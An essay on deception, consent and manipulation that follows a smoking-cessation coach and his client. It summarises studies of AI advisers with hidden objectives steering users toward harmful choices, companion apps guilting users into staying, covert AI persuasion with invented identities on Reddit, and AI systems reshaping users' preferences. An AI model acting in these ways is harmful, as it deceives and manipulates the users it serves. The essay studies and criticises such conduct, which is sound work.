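Dougherty thinks Aisha's reply fails because her friend agreed to a Great Dane. The reply would also fail if she had only suspected that he might object, since she lied in case he objected.

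His explanation is that people waive only the rights they intend to waive, and these intentions have unstated limits. Someone who lets a friend's dog into his flat does not mean to let in a rabid one, even if he never thinks about rabies. On this account, a person has not consented to an event if it has any feature that would have led her to refuse, had she known about it.

Dougherty lets each person decide for herself which features are important enough to count. If she decides that a partner's religion matters to a sexual encounter, others may not dismiss her reason as trivial. Similarly, Ben could not defend himself by saying that a small commission is a silly reason to turn down a good coach. Pointing out that many coaches take commissions would not help him either, because if Ana doesn't know that, she is just as deceived as if the practice were rare.

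The view seems to imply that if knowing about the commission would have stopped Ana from hiring Ben, he had no more permission to ring her every morning than a stranger would. This sounds too harsh, but for Dougherty the serious wrong is the act done without consent, not the deception, and its seriousness depends on how much it matters to people to control acts of that kind. So sex without consent is seriously wrong, but a phone call without consent is a much smaller wrong, and Ana would probably be more upset about the fees she paid.

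### Control over the decision

In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) agree that lying about a deal breaker invalidates consent, but they reject this explanation of why. They think it has several unacceptable consequences.

Dougherty discusses a case in which Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney did not validly consent, but says that Candace's reasonable ignorance excuses her. Bromwich and Millum reply that people often have to check whether consent is valid when there is a real chance that it isn't. For example, a doctor whose patient seems confused after a head injury has to find out whether the patient can make decisions. Two near strangers on a first date very probably have at least one deal breaker between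 them, so if unknown deal breakers invalidate consent, they would have to spend an hour or so discussing possible ones before sleeping together.

Another consequence is that regret could invalidate consent. Suppose Owen truthfully tells Riya that he is married, and she sleeps with him against her principles. Afterwards she feels so guilty that she would have refused if she had known how it would feel. She made a bad decision, but it seems wrong to say that she never consented. Bromwich and Millum also object that later approval could make invalid consent valid. If Ben told Ana about the commission in June and she found that she didn't mind, her consent in January would become valid. This objection seems weaker than the others, because a defender could ask what Ana would have refused in January and ignore what she thinks in June.

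Bromwich and Millum argue that a lie can invalidate consent because it gives the liar control over the other person's decision. In one of their examples, Yadira tells Dashawn that she is collecting for child refugees. He gives her fifty dollars, which she keeps. She knows he would refuse if he knew where the money was going, and she uses that knowledge to get him to agree. In their view, she controls his decision as surely as if she had threatened to post intimate pictures of him online. Deception therefore invalidates consent when it conceals a fact that would have settled the decision and the deceiver has reason to think it would. Candace knew no more about the skis than Courtney did, so she had no such control, and Courtney's consent was valid.

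This account can cover silence as well as lies. A doctor who lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one tells no lie, but the patient will assume the list is complete. Whether Ben's silence misleads Ana in the same way depends on what she can reasonably assume. Most customers know that a shop assistant who recommends a brand of nicotine patch is trying to sell it. But if Ana pays a coach for advice and he tells her which patches to buy, she will probably assume he has only her interests in mind.

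#### Do small deceptions count?

Bromwich and Millum discuss a reply to Dougherty by Neil Manson, who thinks that only strong deal breakers invalidate consent. Manson compares deception to threats. A weak threat can persuade someone to act without making her action involuntary, so a lie that is just enough to secure her consent might also leave that consent valid.

Bromwich and Millum answer that the comparison between lies and threats fails. We ask whether someone could reasonably have been expected to resist a threat, but a successful lie gives the liar all the control he needs as long as the truth would have changed the other person's answer. Someone deceived into sleeping with a married man would take no comfort in knowing that she wouldn't have cared about his marriage if her life had gone slightly differently. This seems right about whether she consented, but it doesn't follow that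 every such lie is equally bad. Ana could reasonably resent some much more than others.

Other critics want to keep a distinction between serious and minor deceptions. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, points out that Dougherty's view covers deception about deal breakers in every part of life. He finds this particularly troubling because deception does so much to smooth social relations. On this view, someone who insincerely praises a friend's cooking to get a second invitation would be eating that second dinner without valid consent if the friend would otherwise not have invited him.

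In 2020, Green revived an older distinction between deception about the nature of an act and deception about the surrounding facts. According to *Sexual Deception* (2023), a conference talk that defends the deal breaker view, Green holds that only the first kind invalidates consent, though the second may be wrong for other reasons. On Green's view, Ana's consent would be valid, since she agreed to coaching and received it.

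But it is often unclear which facts are part of the nature of an act. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, suggest that a deceived person may have validly consented to something other than what happened, and that linguistic conventions help determine what she agreed to. If Ben advertised himself as an "independent" coach, and people ordinarily take that to mean a coach who accepts no money from manufacturers, Ana did not get what she agreed to. If he called himself only a coach, it is less certain whether she did.

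### Testing Ben's commission

Suppose Ben earns €4 on each box of patches that Ana buys on his recommendation. Ana might assume that everybody in the business earns small commissions, and would have hired him even if she had known. Or she might have left her gym because the trainers were selling supplements on commission, in which case she would have hired someone else.

We can use several tests to decide whether the secret matters. Dougherty asks whether this particular person would have refused if she had known the secret. Bromwich and Millum also require that Ben had reason to think she would. We can instead ask what a reasonable person in her position would want to know, or what Ben had a duty to disclose as her adviser.

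| Test | Ana would not have minded | Ana would have refused |
|---|---|---|
| Would this person have refused? | Her consent is valid | Her consent is invalid, though Ben may have an excuse if he could not have known |
| Did Ben mislead her about something he had reason to think would settle her decision? | Her consent is valid | Her consent is invalid if he had reason to think she might refuse |
| Would a reasonable person want to know? | Ben should have told her | Ben should have told her |
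| Did his role require him to tell her? | Ben should have told her | Ben should have told her |

The difference between the top two rows depends on what Ben knew. If he kept quiet because he was afraid of losing a client, he can hardly claim he had no idea she might refuse. If it never occurred to him that anyone would care, her consent may still be valid on Bromwich and Millum's account, although he was careless.

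The second Ana might also have hired Ben but bought her patches at the supermarket. In that case her consent to the coaching is valid and her complaint concerns only the purchases. Whether a hidden extra was a deal breaker depends on what knowing about it would have stopped her from doing.

The reasonable person test is more useful to a coach who has just met a client, because he can apply it without knowing her history. Most people who pay for advice would want to know that the adviser earns money from what he recommends. But the test doesn't protect people with unusual objections. Dougherty suggests that a man who will sleep only with people born under Pisces may have to say so, since nobody else would think to mention it. If Ana refuses to take advice from anyone who eats meat, it is likewise up to her to raise the subject, but Ben may not lie about it once she has asked.

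The test based on Ben's duty as an adviser explains why his role matters. Ana pays him to use his judgement for her benefit, so he should disclose anything that gives him a reason to use it for another purpose. The commission gives him such a reason, but his plan to buy a boat does not, unless he needs the commission to pay for it. This test is also easier to apply than a general demand for openness, which could require him to discuss almost anything.

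A coach who breaches this duty does not always lose the client's consent. If Ana would not have minded the commission, she can complain that Ben should have told her about it, but she cannot say that he rang her every morning without her consent. Ben cannot tell whether she would mind, so the sensible course is to mention the commission before she signs.

### When the payment changes the advice

A commission may affect what Ben recommends. If a cheaper brand would suit Ana just as well and he recommends the expensive one to earn €4, she is paying him for bad advice, which her consent to the coaching doesn't cover.

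The same problem can arise with AI systems, which may have instructions the user cannot see. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how much difference such instructions make. They recruited 233 adults through the Chinese app WeChat and the research platform Prolific. Each participant worked through three hypothetical problems, either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend.

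Every problem had four possible solutions. The researchers had designed one to be the best and the other three to be harmful in some way. One harmful fitness tracker, for example, was cheap at first but required a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

All the advisers ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three:

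- a neutral adviser, with instructions to help the user
- an adviser with a hidden objective, whose instructions promised it 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one
- an adviser with the same objective and a list of established manipulation tactics.

The table shows how often participants changed their preferences for the worse or for the better. A change for the worse includes switching from one harmful option to another.

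| Change in preference | Neutral adviser | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, for the worse | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases, for the better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems, for the worse | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems, for the better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, but the gap is still large. The rate of changes for the worse was 35.8% with the neutral adviser and 62.3% with the adviser that had a hidden objective.

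Most participants still found the manipulative advisers helpful. For purchases, 86.8% found the adviser with a hidden objective helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Without being asked, 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. This rose to 28.9% for the adviser with the list of tactics, perhaps because the list made its manipulation easier to notice.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway people, since the list of tactics added so little. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because even the adviser without the list had more than a hidden objective. It was also instructed to work out what the user believed and felt, and to consider vulnerabilities linked to the user's personality.

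The experiment also had no group that knew about the objective, so it cannot show how much of the effect depended on secrecy. Disclosed defaults work about as well as hidden ones, at least when little is at stake, and some users might likewise have followed a biased adviser even after a warning. Participants did not spend their own money, and the advisers had instructions to steer them toward harm, which is much worse than taking a commission on an adequate nicotine patch. The results are best read as evidence that users often fail to notice when an AI adviser is working against them.

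#### Paid recommendations from a chatbot

A company that runs a chatbot could take money from a seller to show a labelled advertisement beside an answer that the chatbot would have given anyway. It could also take money to have the chatbot recommend the seller's product more often, without disclosing the payment.

In the second arrangement, a user who asks for the best patches gets recommendations for acceptable ones that earn the company money. The tests that apply to Ben also apply to the company. Most people would want to know about the payment, and a company that offers impartial advice has a duty to disclose it. A "sponsored" label would be an improvement, but the user still would not know whether a better product had moved down the list to make room.

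Companies can put the same question to the chatbot many times, with and without the sponsor's instructions, and compare the answers. Ben has no such way to find out what he would have recommended if nobody had paid him, because he cannot rerun his conversation with Ana.

### When the payment changes nothing

Suppose Ben would have recommended the same patches without a commission. They are the cheapest and the best, and Ana is no worse off for buying them. She may still be angry if she learns about the commission, which raises the question of whether she has grounds for complaint.

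#### Example – The judge

A judge has decided, on good evidence, to rule for the defendant in a property dispute. That evening the defendant sends him €5,000, which he keeps. The next day he rules for the defendant, as he had already decided to do.

The claimant was going to lose, and rightly, but she was entitled to a judge who was not paid by the other side, and she did not get one. Neither she nor anyone else can know that the money made no difference.

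When Ana tries to assess Ben's advice, she is in a similar position to people who come before a court, though he owes her less than a court owes them. She hired a coach because she doesn't know much about nicotine patches, so she can't easily tell good advice from advice that someone has paid him to give. By hiding his commission, Ben takes away her reason to ask a pharmacist for a second opinion.

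Ben may also be wrong that the €4 made no difference. He sincerely believes it, but a person with a financial interest in a conclusion is badly placed to judge how he reached it. A client should therefore be able to examine the claim that a payment did not alter the advice.

These reasons apply only if what the coach hides could plausibly have influenced the advice. Suppose Ben secretly hopes that coaching Ana will give him something to talk about at dinner parties. If he doesn't reveal who she is, and his hope gives him no reason to advise her differently, he doesn't seem to wrong her by keeping that hope to himself.

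So a hidden payment can wrong Ana even if it changes nothing, but the wrong is usually smaller. She has lost a chance to check the advice and has trusted Ben on a false basis, though she hasn't lost money or followed a worse plan. If she would have hired him anyway, her consent is also valid, and he may owe her only an apology and an honest account of the payments.

### When the user tries to leave

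Hidden aims can also affect how long a relationship lasts. A coach who charges by the month earns more if his client stays, so he might make her feel guilty about leaving. Companies that sell AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, have a similar incentive because they earn from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what AI companion apps do when a user says goodbye. In data from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. The researchers then sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye.

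Two of the researchers classified the replies, counting one as manipulative if, for example, it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at a reward for staying or implied that leaving would hurt the companion.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is about 31%, or 37.4% without Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the replies reflect what the companies designed the apps for. That is plausible, but an audit of replies cannot show whether anyone planned them. Some may come from characters that happen to be clingy.

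#### Which replies keep people talking?

In a further experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion the researchers had built, and then had to say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

A separate group of 1,137 people each read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The ordinary goodbye was less warm in this experiment than in the first.

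| Reply to the farewell | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) | Inclination to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
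| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than the ordinary goodbye. The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times must be in the number of messages, since time rose about sixfold at most. Many of the extra messages were polite or irritated attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the participant said again that they were going.

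Curiosity explained much of the effect of hinting that there was one more thing to say, and anger helped explain why people answered the other replies. Enjoyment did not seem to be the reason people stayed. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked about as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one.

The size of the effect should not be exaggerated. An extra minute and a half is a short time, and a person told there is one more thing to hear will naturally ask what it is. The participants were also paid and had a single conversation, whereas some users talk to the same companion for months.

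#### What is hidden from the user?

When an AI companion begs a user to stay, the user can see the plea but may not know the reason for it. If a company designed the plea to increase its income, the plea presents a commercial aim as a friend's distress.

Not all of these replies fail the deal breaker test. The hint that worked best did not make people more inclined to quit the app, although they rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. Many users might accept it as a minor annoyance. Judging by the ratings, the pretended grab and the plea would put off many more users.

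But a user who says goodbye also withdraws her consent to the conversation, even if she agreed to it an hour earlier. A reply designed to get round her decision to leave is therefore harder to defend than the same charm earlier in the evening, whether or not she would have downloaded the app anyway.

### Invented identities on r/ChangeMyView

A person may consent to an attempt to persuade her without knowing who is making it. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

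In April 2025 the forum's moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been secretly posting comments written by AI. The AI accounts made more than 1,700 comments over several months, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Some posed as people such as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

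Notebookcheck reported that the AI system also had access to personal details of the people it was answering, including their age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views, as inferred from their earlier posts. The moderators accused the researchers of adding this information on their own, after the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based only on values.

#### Results and reactions

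Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that a draft of the study found the AI comments three to six times more persuasive than human ones, measured by deltas. The researchers said that comments written without personal details did almost as well as personalised ones. The study compared the AI comments with what human members ordinarily wrote, not with comments by people trying to match the AI system's effort. It also doesn't show how much the invented identities contributed.

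A spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* that the university's ethics committee had told the researchers beforehand that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes. The committee's decisions were not legally binding.

The researchers emailed the moderators to admit that they had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, and apologised. In the email, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they said the subject's "high societal importance" had made such a study crucial even if it meant disobeying the rules.

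The moderators complained to the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported them as saying that the university's ethics commission investigated and gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The moderators had also asked the university to block publication, but it replied that it had no authority to do so and that the project "yields important insights". According to 404 Media, the researchers decided not to publish after Reddit banned the accounts and issued formal legal demands.

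#### What had the members agreed to?

Members who posted an opinion had agreed to have their view tested, and perhaps changed, through argument. But the forum's rule limited who could take part, as in a version of the dog case where the friend says, "You can bring your dog as long as it isn't a Chihuahua." Some members might not have minded hearing from an AI system, but the researchers knew the rule and had no reason to assume that any particular member would make an exception. Members had not agreed to be research participants either.

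The secret use of AI and the invented identities affected people differently. If a sound argument changed a member's mind about a tax, it remains sound after she learns that software wrote it. She may still feel cheated, because she spent an hour answering someone who wasn't there. Like Ana, who complained about a commission that changed nothing, she got good reasons but trusted their source on a false basis.

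An invented identity can add false evidence to an argument. When a commenter says that, as a trauma counsellor, he has seen how abuse victims behave, he is offering his experience as evidence, but that experience was invented. A member who changed her mind because of it would need to reconsider the question.

The researchers' appeal to the importance of the subject could at most show that something outweighed the wrong to the members, not that the members consented. The researchers could have run a more open study by asking the moderators to announce that some comments over the next few months would come from AI accounts. Such a warning might have made members suspicious of everyone and distorted the results, which is a real drawback. But the researchers could have tested whether AI arguments change people's minds without having any account claim to be a rape victim.

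## When coaching changes the goal itself

Members of r/ChangeMyView post their opinions because they want other people to test them. Ana only wanted to stop smoking, but by the end of the coaching in version E, she wants a different life.

#### Example – Ana moves to the coast

As they agreed, Ben asks Ana to notice when she wants a cigarette. She finds that the craving is worst at work and weakest outdoors. He suggests a weekend sailing course, and she loves it. A year later she has stopped smoking, left her job and moved to a small town on the coast, where she earns half as much and rarely sees her old friends. When she hired Ben, she valued that job and those friends and would have been dismayed, but she now says she has never been happier.

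Suppose Ben hid nothing, earned nothing extra and used only methods that Ana had agreed to. The goal test still gives no single answer, because Ana has had two goals. Asking her doesn't settle the matter either. She liked her job when she consented to the coaching, and her consent covered help with cigarettes. The coaching then changed her into the person who lives on the coast and approves of what Ben did. When Ben points out how happy she is, he is relying on a judgment that he helped to shape.

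### Judging by the earlier goal or the later one

We could judge Ben by the goals Ana had when she hired him, so that he can't improve the verdict by changing what she wants. By this standard he did well on the cigarettes and badly on nearly everything else.

But sometimes a person's starting goals are what she needs help with. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences its user, Charlie, has at the start. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of effect "lock-in".

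Sticking to the earlier goal can also make someone miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate being one. Judged by his original goal, the assistant should get him writing and keep him writing, however much he comes to dislike it.

Judging by the later goal avoids these results, and people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But it also gives an adviser a reason to make the client easier to please. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice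 ends up eating badly without guilt and really is satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

One compromise is to judge each moment by the standard the person has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues test this with the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100 because he doesn't want it. Afterwards he likes such material and scores each exposure at +100. Over three or more steps, the system gets a higher total by converting him.

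Stopping the system from planning that far ahead might help, but short-sighted planning causes other problems. A website optimized only for the next click will always offer clickbait, while planning further ahead can account for the trust that clickbait would lose.

Carroll and colleagues think common ways of training AI systems come close to applying these standards. A recommender system that learns from clicks uses something like the moment-by-moment standard. A chatbot that learns from people's ratings of its answers uses something like the later standard, since people rate the answers after reading them. Both comparisons simplify how the training works.

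### A model in which the adviser can change the standard

Carroll and colleagues also give the problem a mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes actions, the world changes in response, and a fixed reward function scores each step. In their version, the reward function can change as well. The model has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
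- Θ, the person's possible states of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions the adviser can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the person in state of mind θ, leads to world state s′ and state of mind θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to a step.

An action can therefore change the person's state of mind from θ to θ′, which also changes the function that scores the adviser. Carroll and colleagues say that an adviser influences a person if the person's state of mind develops differently than it would have if the adviser had done nothing.

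#### Example – Scoring Ben's options

Suppose Ana can have only two standards, the one she starts with and the one she acquires on the coast. Each number below is an invented total for everything that follows from Ben's choice.

| What Ben does | Score by Ana's starting standard | Score by her final standard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Helps her stop smoking, as she asked | 6 | 6 |
| Remakes her life | 2 | 9 |

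Helping as asked scores highest by her starting standard, with a 6, but remaking her life scores highest by her final standard, with a 9. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no option is best by every standard the person could come to have.

If we add the two columns, help narrowly beats remaking, 12 to 11. This assumes that a point means the same to both Anas, which the model doesn't guarantee. If the later Ana feels everything twice as strongly, her column should count double, and remaking wins 20 to 18.

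#### A rule against any loss

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids such comparisons. A plan π is "unambiguously desirable" only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score by standard θ and π_noop is the plan of doing nothing. In other words, no version of the person may think the plan worse than doing nothing.

Remaking Ana's life fails because it scores 2 by her starting standard, while doing nothing scores 3. Help passes. Doing nothing always passes too, so Carroll and colleagues add that the adviser should not choose a plan if another permitted plan is better by one standard and at least as good by all the others. Help scores higher than doing nothing in both columns, so it is the only choice left.

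This seems the right answer for Ana, but the rule is very strict. Suppose the move to the coast were slightly less bad for her, so that remaking scores (2.9, 9). She would lose a tenth of a point by her starting standard, perhaps the equivalent of one dull weekend, and gain six points by her final standard. Many people would welcome such a change, but the rule still forbids it. If help with smoking were not available, the rule would require Ben to do nothing.

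At (3, 9), the rule allows remaking but doesn't rank it above or below help, because each is better by one of the standards. So a difference of a tenth of a point determines whether remaking her life is forbidden or ranks equally with the best option. We could allow small losses when the gains are large, but then we would have to weigh one Ana's loss against the other's gain, which the rule was meant to avoid.

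The rule also takes into account every standard the adviser could bring about, including ones he doesn't intend to. Suppose Ben could turn Ana into a defiant smoker who would score the help at 1. The rule then forbids him to help her stop smoking, because that version of Ana would object, even though she will never exist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings doing nothing may be the only plan that satisfies the rule.

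Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either encourages influence people would object to or makes the adviser too cautious. One standard judges the adviser by what the person would have come to want without him. This lets her goals develop, but gives him no credit for helping her to better goals than she would have reached alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that humans generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it, and they don't conclude that helping people is hopeless.

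#### What the scores leave out

The same scores can fit very different events. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story attached to a model can make an objectionable influence seem desirable. A score of (2, 9) fits Ana's move to the coast, but it would also fit her if she were recruited into a cult that made her give up her job and friends and left her blissfully happy.

People would judge these cases differently because of how the change happened. That is hard to express in the model, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, because each reward function scores steps in the world and not the change from one reward function to another. Someone may want to become fonder of exercise, or want nobody to tamper with her love of her job, but the model can represent such wishes only indirectly.

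### Judging by how the change came about

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she came to have it. On his account, it is hers only if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that hampers reflection, and she must be minimally rational and not deceiving herself.

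We could apply this test by asking Ana, now on the coast, to review the past year in detail. If she has no objection to how Ben suggested sailing, or to the conversations in which she decided to leave her job, her new goals are her own. If she learns that he praised her only when she talked about the sea, and this disturbs her, her goals fail the test.

This is better than asking whether she is happy, since she could love the coast and still resent how she got there. But Ana looks back after the coaching, which may have changed her views about coaching too. A cult member might review her recruitment calmly and approve of every step. Christman's condition about hampered reflection is meant to exclude such cases. To apply it, we need to recognise what hampers reflection without relying on the person's own opinion. Exhaustion and isolation are fairly obvious examples, but it is harder to say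 whether a year of admiring one's coach also counts.

#### Attention and pressure

In an essay on the Blog of the APA, Richard Pettigrew asks why consent sometimes fails when it rests on preferences formed under unjust social pressure, even though other preferences formed that way can support valid consent.

Pettigrew's main example is Holt, who has never wanted children. Society penalises childless people and Holt's partner adds to the pressure, so Holt has a child, still without wanting one. Raising the child then changes how Holt sees parenthood. Imaginative play, which had seemed dull and repetitive, now seems a way to form a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, this consent is fully effective.

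In Pettigrew's contrasting cases, people come to want what society demands because wanting anything else is dangerous, or because they have never encountered another way of thinking. He thinks these people had little room to make up their own minds, or lacked what they needed to do so. Holt came to value parenthood by paying attention to it. The pressure on Holt was unjust, but it did not determine what Holt would think of the experience.

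Pettigrew is writing about unjust societies and families, but his distinction also applies to coaching. If Ana came to love sailing by doing it, including on cold days when she was seasick, her new preference came from attention to sailing itself. If she came to love it because Ben became distant whenever she mentioned the city, her preference resembles those of people who learn to want what is safe.

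However, attention does not always protect the client, because an adviser can choose what the client pays attention to. A cult also offers long and intense contact with its way of life. Ana should see the coast in winter as well as in July, and stay in touch with people who think she is making a mistake.

#### Choosing to acquire a new value

So far the change has happened to Ana, but people also set out to change what they value. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about how they do this. In one example, a student takes a music class because she hopes to come to love classical music. She can't yet listen out of love for it, and may have to bribe herself to stay awake. But she knows that the bribe is a poor reason to listen, and that there is a better one she can't yet fully appreciate. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value the person has yet to acquire.

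An aspiring person is hard to place in the table of scores. The class is tedious by her starting standard, but she already regards that standard as inadequate and does not yet have the final one. She is working toward a goal she only partly understands, whereas someone who makes a self-binding agreement is protecting a goal she already has.

In the example, Ana never told Ben that she wanted to become someone who cares less about her career, so the change was not an agreed goal from the start. But suppose that after the weekend course she asked him to help her find out whether she could live that way. From then on she would be taking part in the change, and it would be much harder to say that he imposed it on her.

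Aspiration still leaves people open to manipulation. The music student relies on her teacher to tell her what is worth hearing, and a cult recruit may also be trying hard to become a better person. Since Ana can't yet judge the life she is working toward, she depends on Ben to describe it honestly and to let her give up.

### What Ana would want on ideal reflection

An imagined copy of Ana with unlimited time to reflect would be a less partial judge than Ana before or after the coaching. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes asks whether the result of such reflection is well defined, what to do if endless thinking would drive the copy mad, and how many people would end up with true beliefs. He also worries that an AI system following the copy would not accept correction from the actual person.

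A commenter on his post compared the problem to that of a translator guiding a busload of strangers around Italy. The country is large and the trip is short, so there is no "true" trip that everyone would prefer on reflection. Ana may be in the same position. Perhaps she could live well on the coast or in the city, and she wouldn't discover by thinking longer that she had wanted one of them all along. If so, Ben's suggestion of a sailing course may have decided which of two good lives she got.

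Another commenter outlined, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center. Under it, an AI system would take an action only if the person's future selves approved of it overall. The system would consult the future selves that could result from any of its possible actions, not just the one that this action would produce.

For Ana, this means asking three future selves whether Ben should remake her life. The self he leaves alone and the self he helps with smoking keep her starting standard, so both say no. Only the self on the coast says yes. This deals with the problem of an adviser who creates his own supporter, but the result depends on how we count his options. If Ben could get her to the coast in three different ways, three future selves would approve and two would object. According to the commenter, the proposal needs a reasonable way to weight the possible actions,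 which is difficult to find.

### Byrnes's case against a precise definition

Byrnes is looking for a definition of manipulation exact enough that even a very capable system could not find a loophole in it. Some AI researchers call such a definition a "True Name."

His argument that there may be none begins with how people ordinarily explain actions. We treat what a person wants as a starting point, with no earlier cause. If Ana presses a button because a stranger lied to her about what it does, we trace the action back to the stranger's wishes instead of hers, and say that he manipulated her. On this view, helping someone means letting more of what happens start from what they want.

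Byrnes thinks this picture is false, because what people want always has causes. An empty stomach releases a hormone that makes us want food, and upbringing, the people around us and chance shape our deepest wishes. The better an adviser can predict how his words will change Ana's goals, the less sense it makes to say he is leaving those goals to her. Whatever Ben says or leaves unsaid about sailing will affect what she comes to want.

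Byrnes then looks for a replacement. One idea is to define an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means. For example, we can predict that a chess grandmaster will win without being able to predict her moves. This doesn't help with changed goals, since a person brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible might pursue them ingeniously and still fit the definition. Another idea is to have an AI system avoid large effects on the world, including on people's goals. But this doesn't separate good advice from bad, since either can change someone's life.

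He fears that the lack of a definition would matter most in a system that strongly wanted some outcome. Even if the system were averse to manipulating people, it might gradually shift their values and consider this helpful advice. He suggests that people do this too, which is why there is a book called *How to Win Friends and Influence People* rather than one about manipulating them.

A line between manipulation and consented coaching could still exist even though this picture of free will is mistaken. One commenter described deception, without mentioning free will, as giving someone false or partial information that predictably leads her to form false beliefs and act on them in a way that serves the deceiver. This description covers the lie about the button but not version E, in which Ben deceives nobody.

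Another commenter argued that a precise definition probably exists, though nobody has found it. Any general intelligence has to break large problems into smaller ones, and it would fail if the part working on one problem took over the other parts. So a capable mind must already have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Byrnes answered that people do this simply by keeping the larger aim in mind while working on the smaller one. The commenter replied that people often lose sight of the larger aim, and called the original argument "frustratingly non-constructive".

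Byrnes calls his conclusion a guess, and he wants something more exact than a coach or client needs. The replies to him are therefore worth considering even if none provides a True Name.

### Replies to Byrnes

#### Comparing the person with how she would have been

Max Harms, who researches how to make AI systems open to correction, suggested as a stopgap penalising a system for making a person's values differ from what they would have been if the system had done nothing. He admitted that this would discourage even harmless conversations about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that the problem was worse than that, because plain facts also change what people want.

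In the discussion under Byrnes's post, Harms replied that his proposal protects a person's final goals (what they value for its own sake) but lets the system change their plans. If the system tells him that a shop is closed, he drops his plan to go there but still values the same things. It should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note that his objection might be overstated, although the proposal still didn't help with the kind of AI he studies.

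The distinction works well for simple cases. If Ben tells Ana that the chemist has run out of patches, he changes her plan for the afternoon. Version E is less clear. Perhaps Ana always wanted to be calm and useful, and found a better way to achieve this. Or perhaps she used to value her career for its own sake and now doesn't. People seldom have a list of final goals we could consult, and Ana could sincerely describe her year either way.

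The comparison with inaction also gives an odd result when someone else is influencing Ana. Suppose a cult would recruit her if Ben did nothing. Keeping her values close to what they would have been without him then means letting the cult recruit her.

#### Honesty about predictions, consent for preferences

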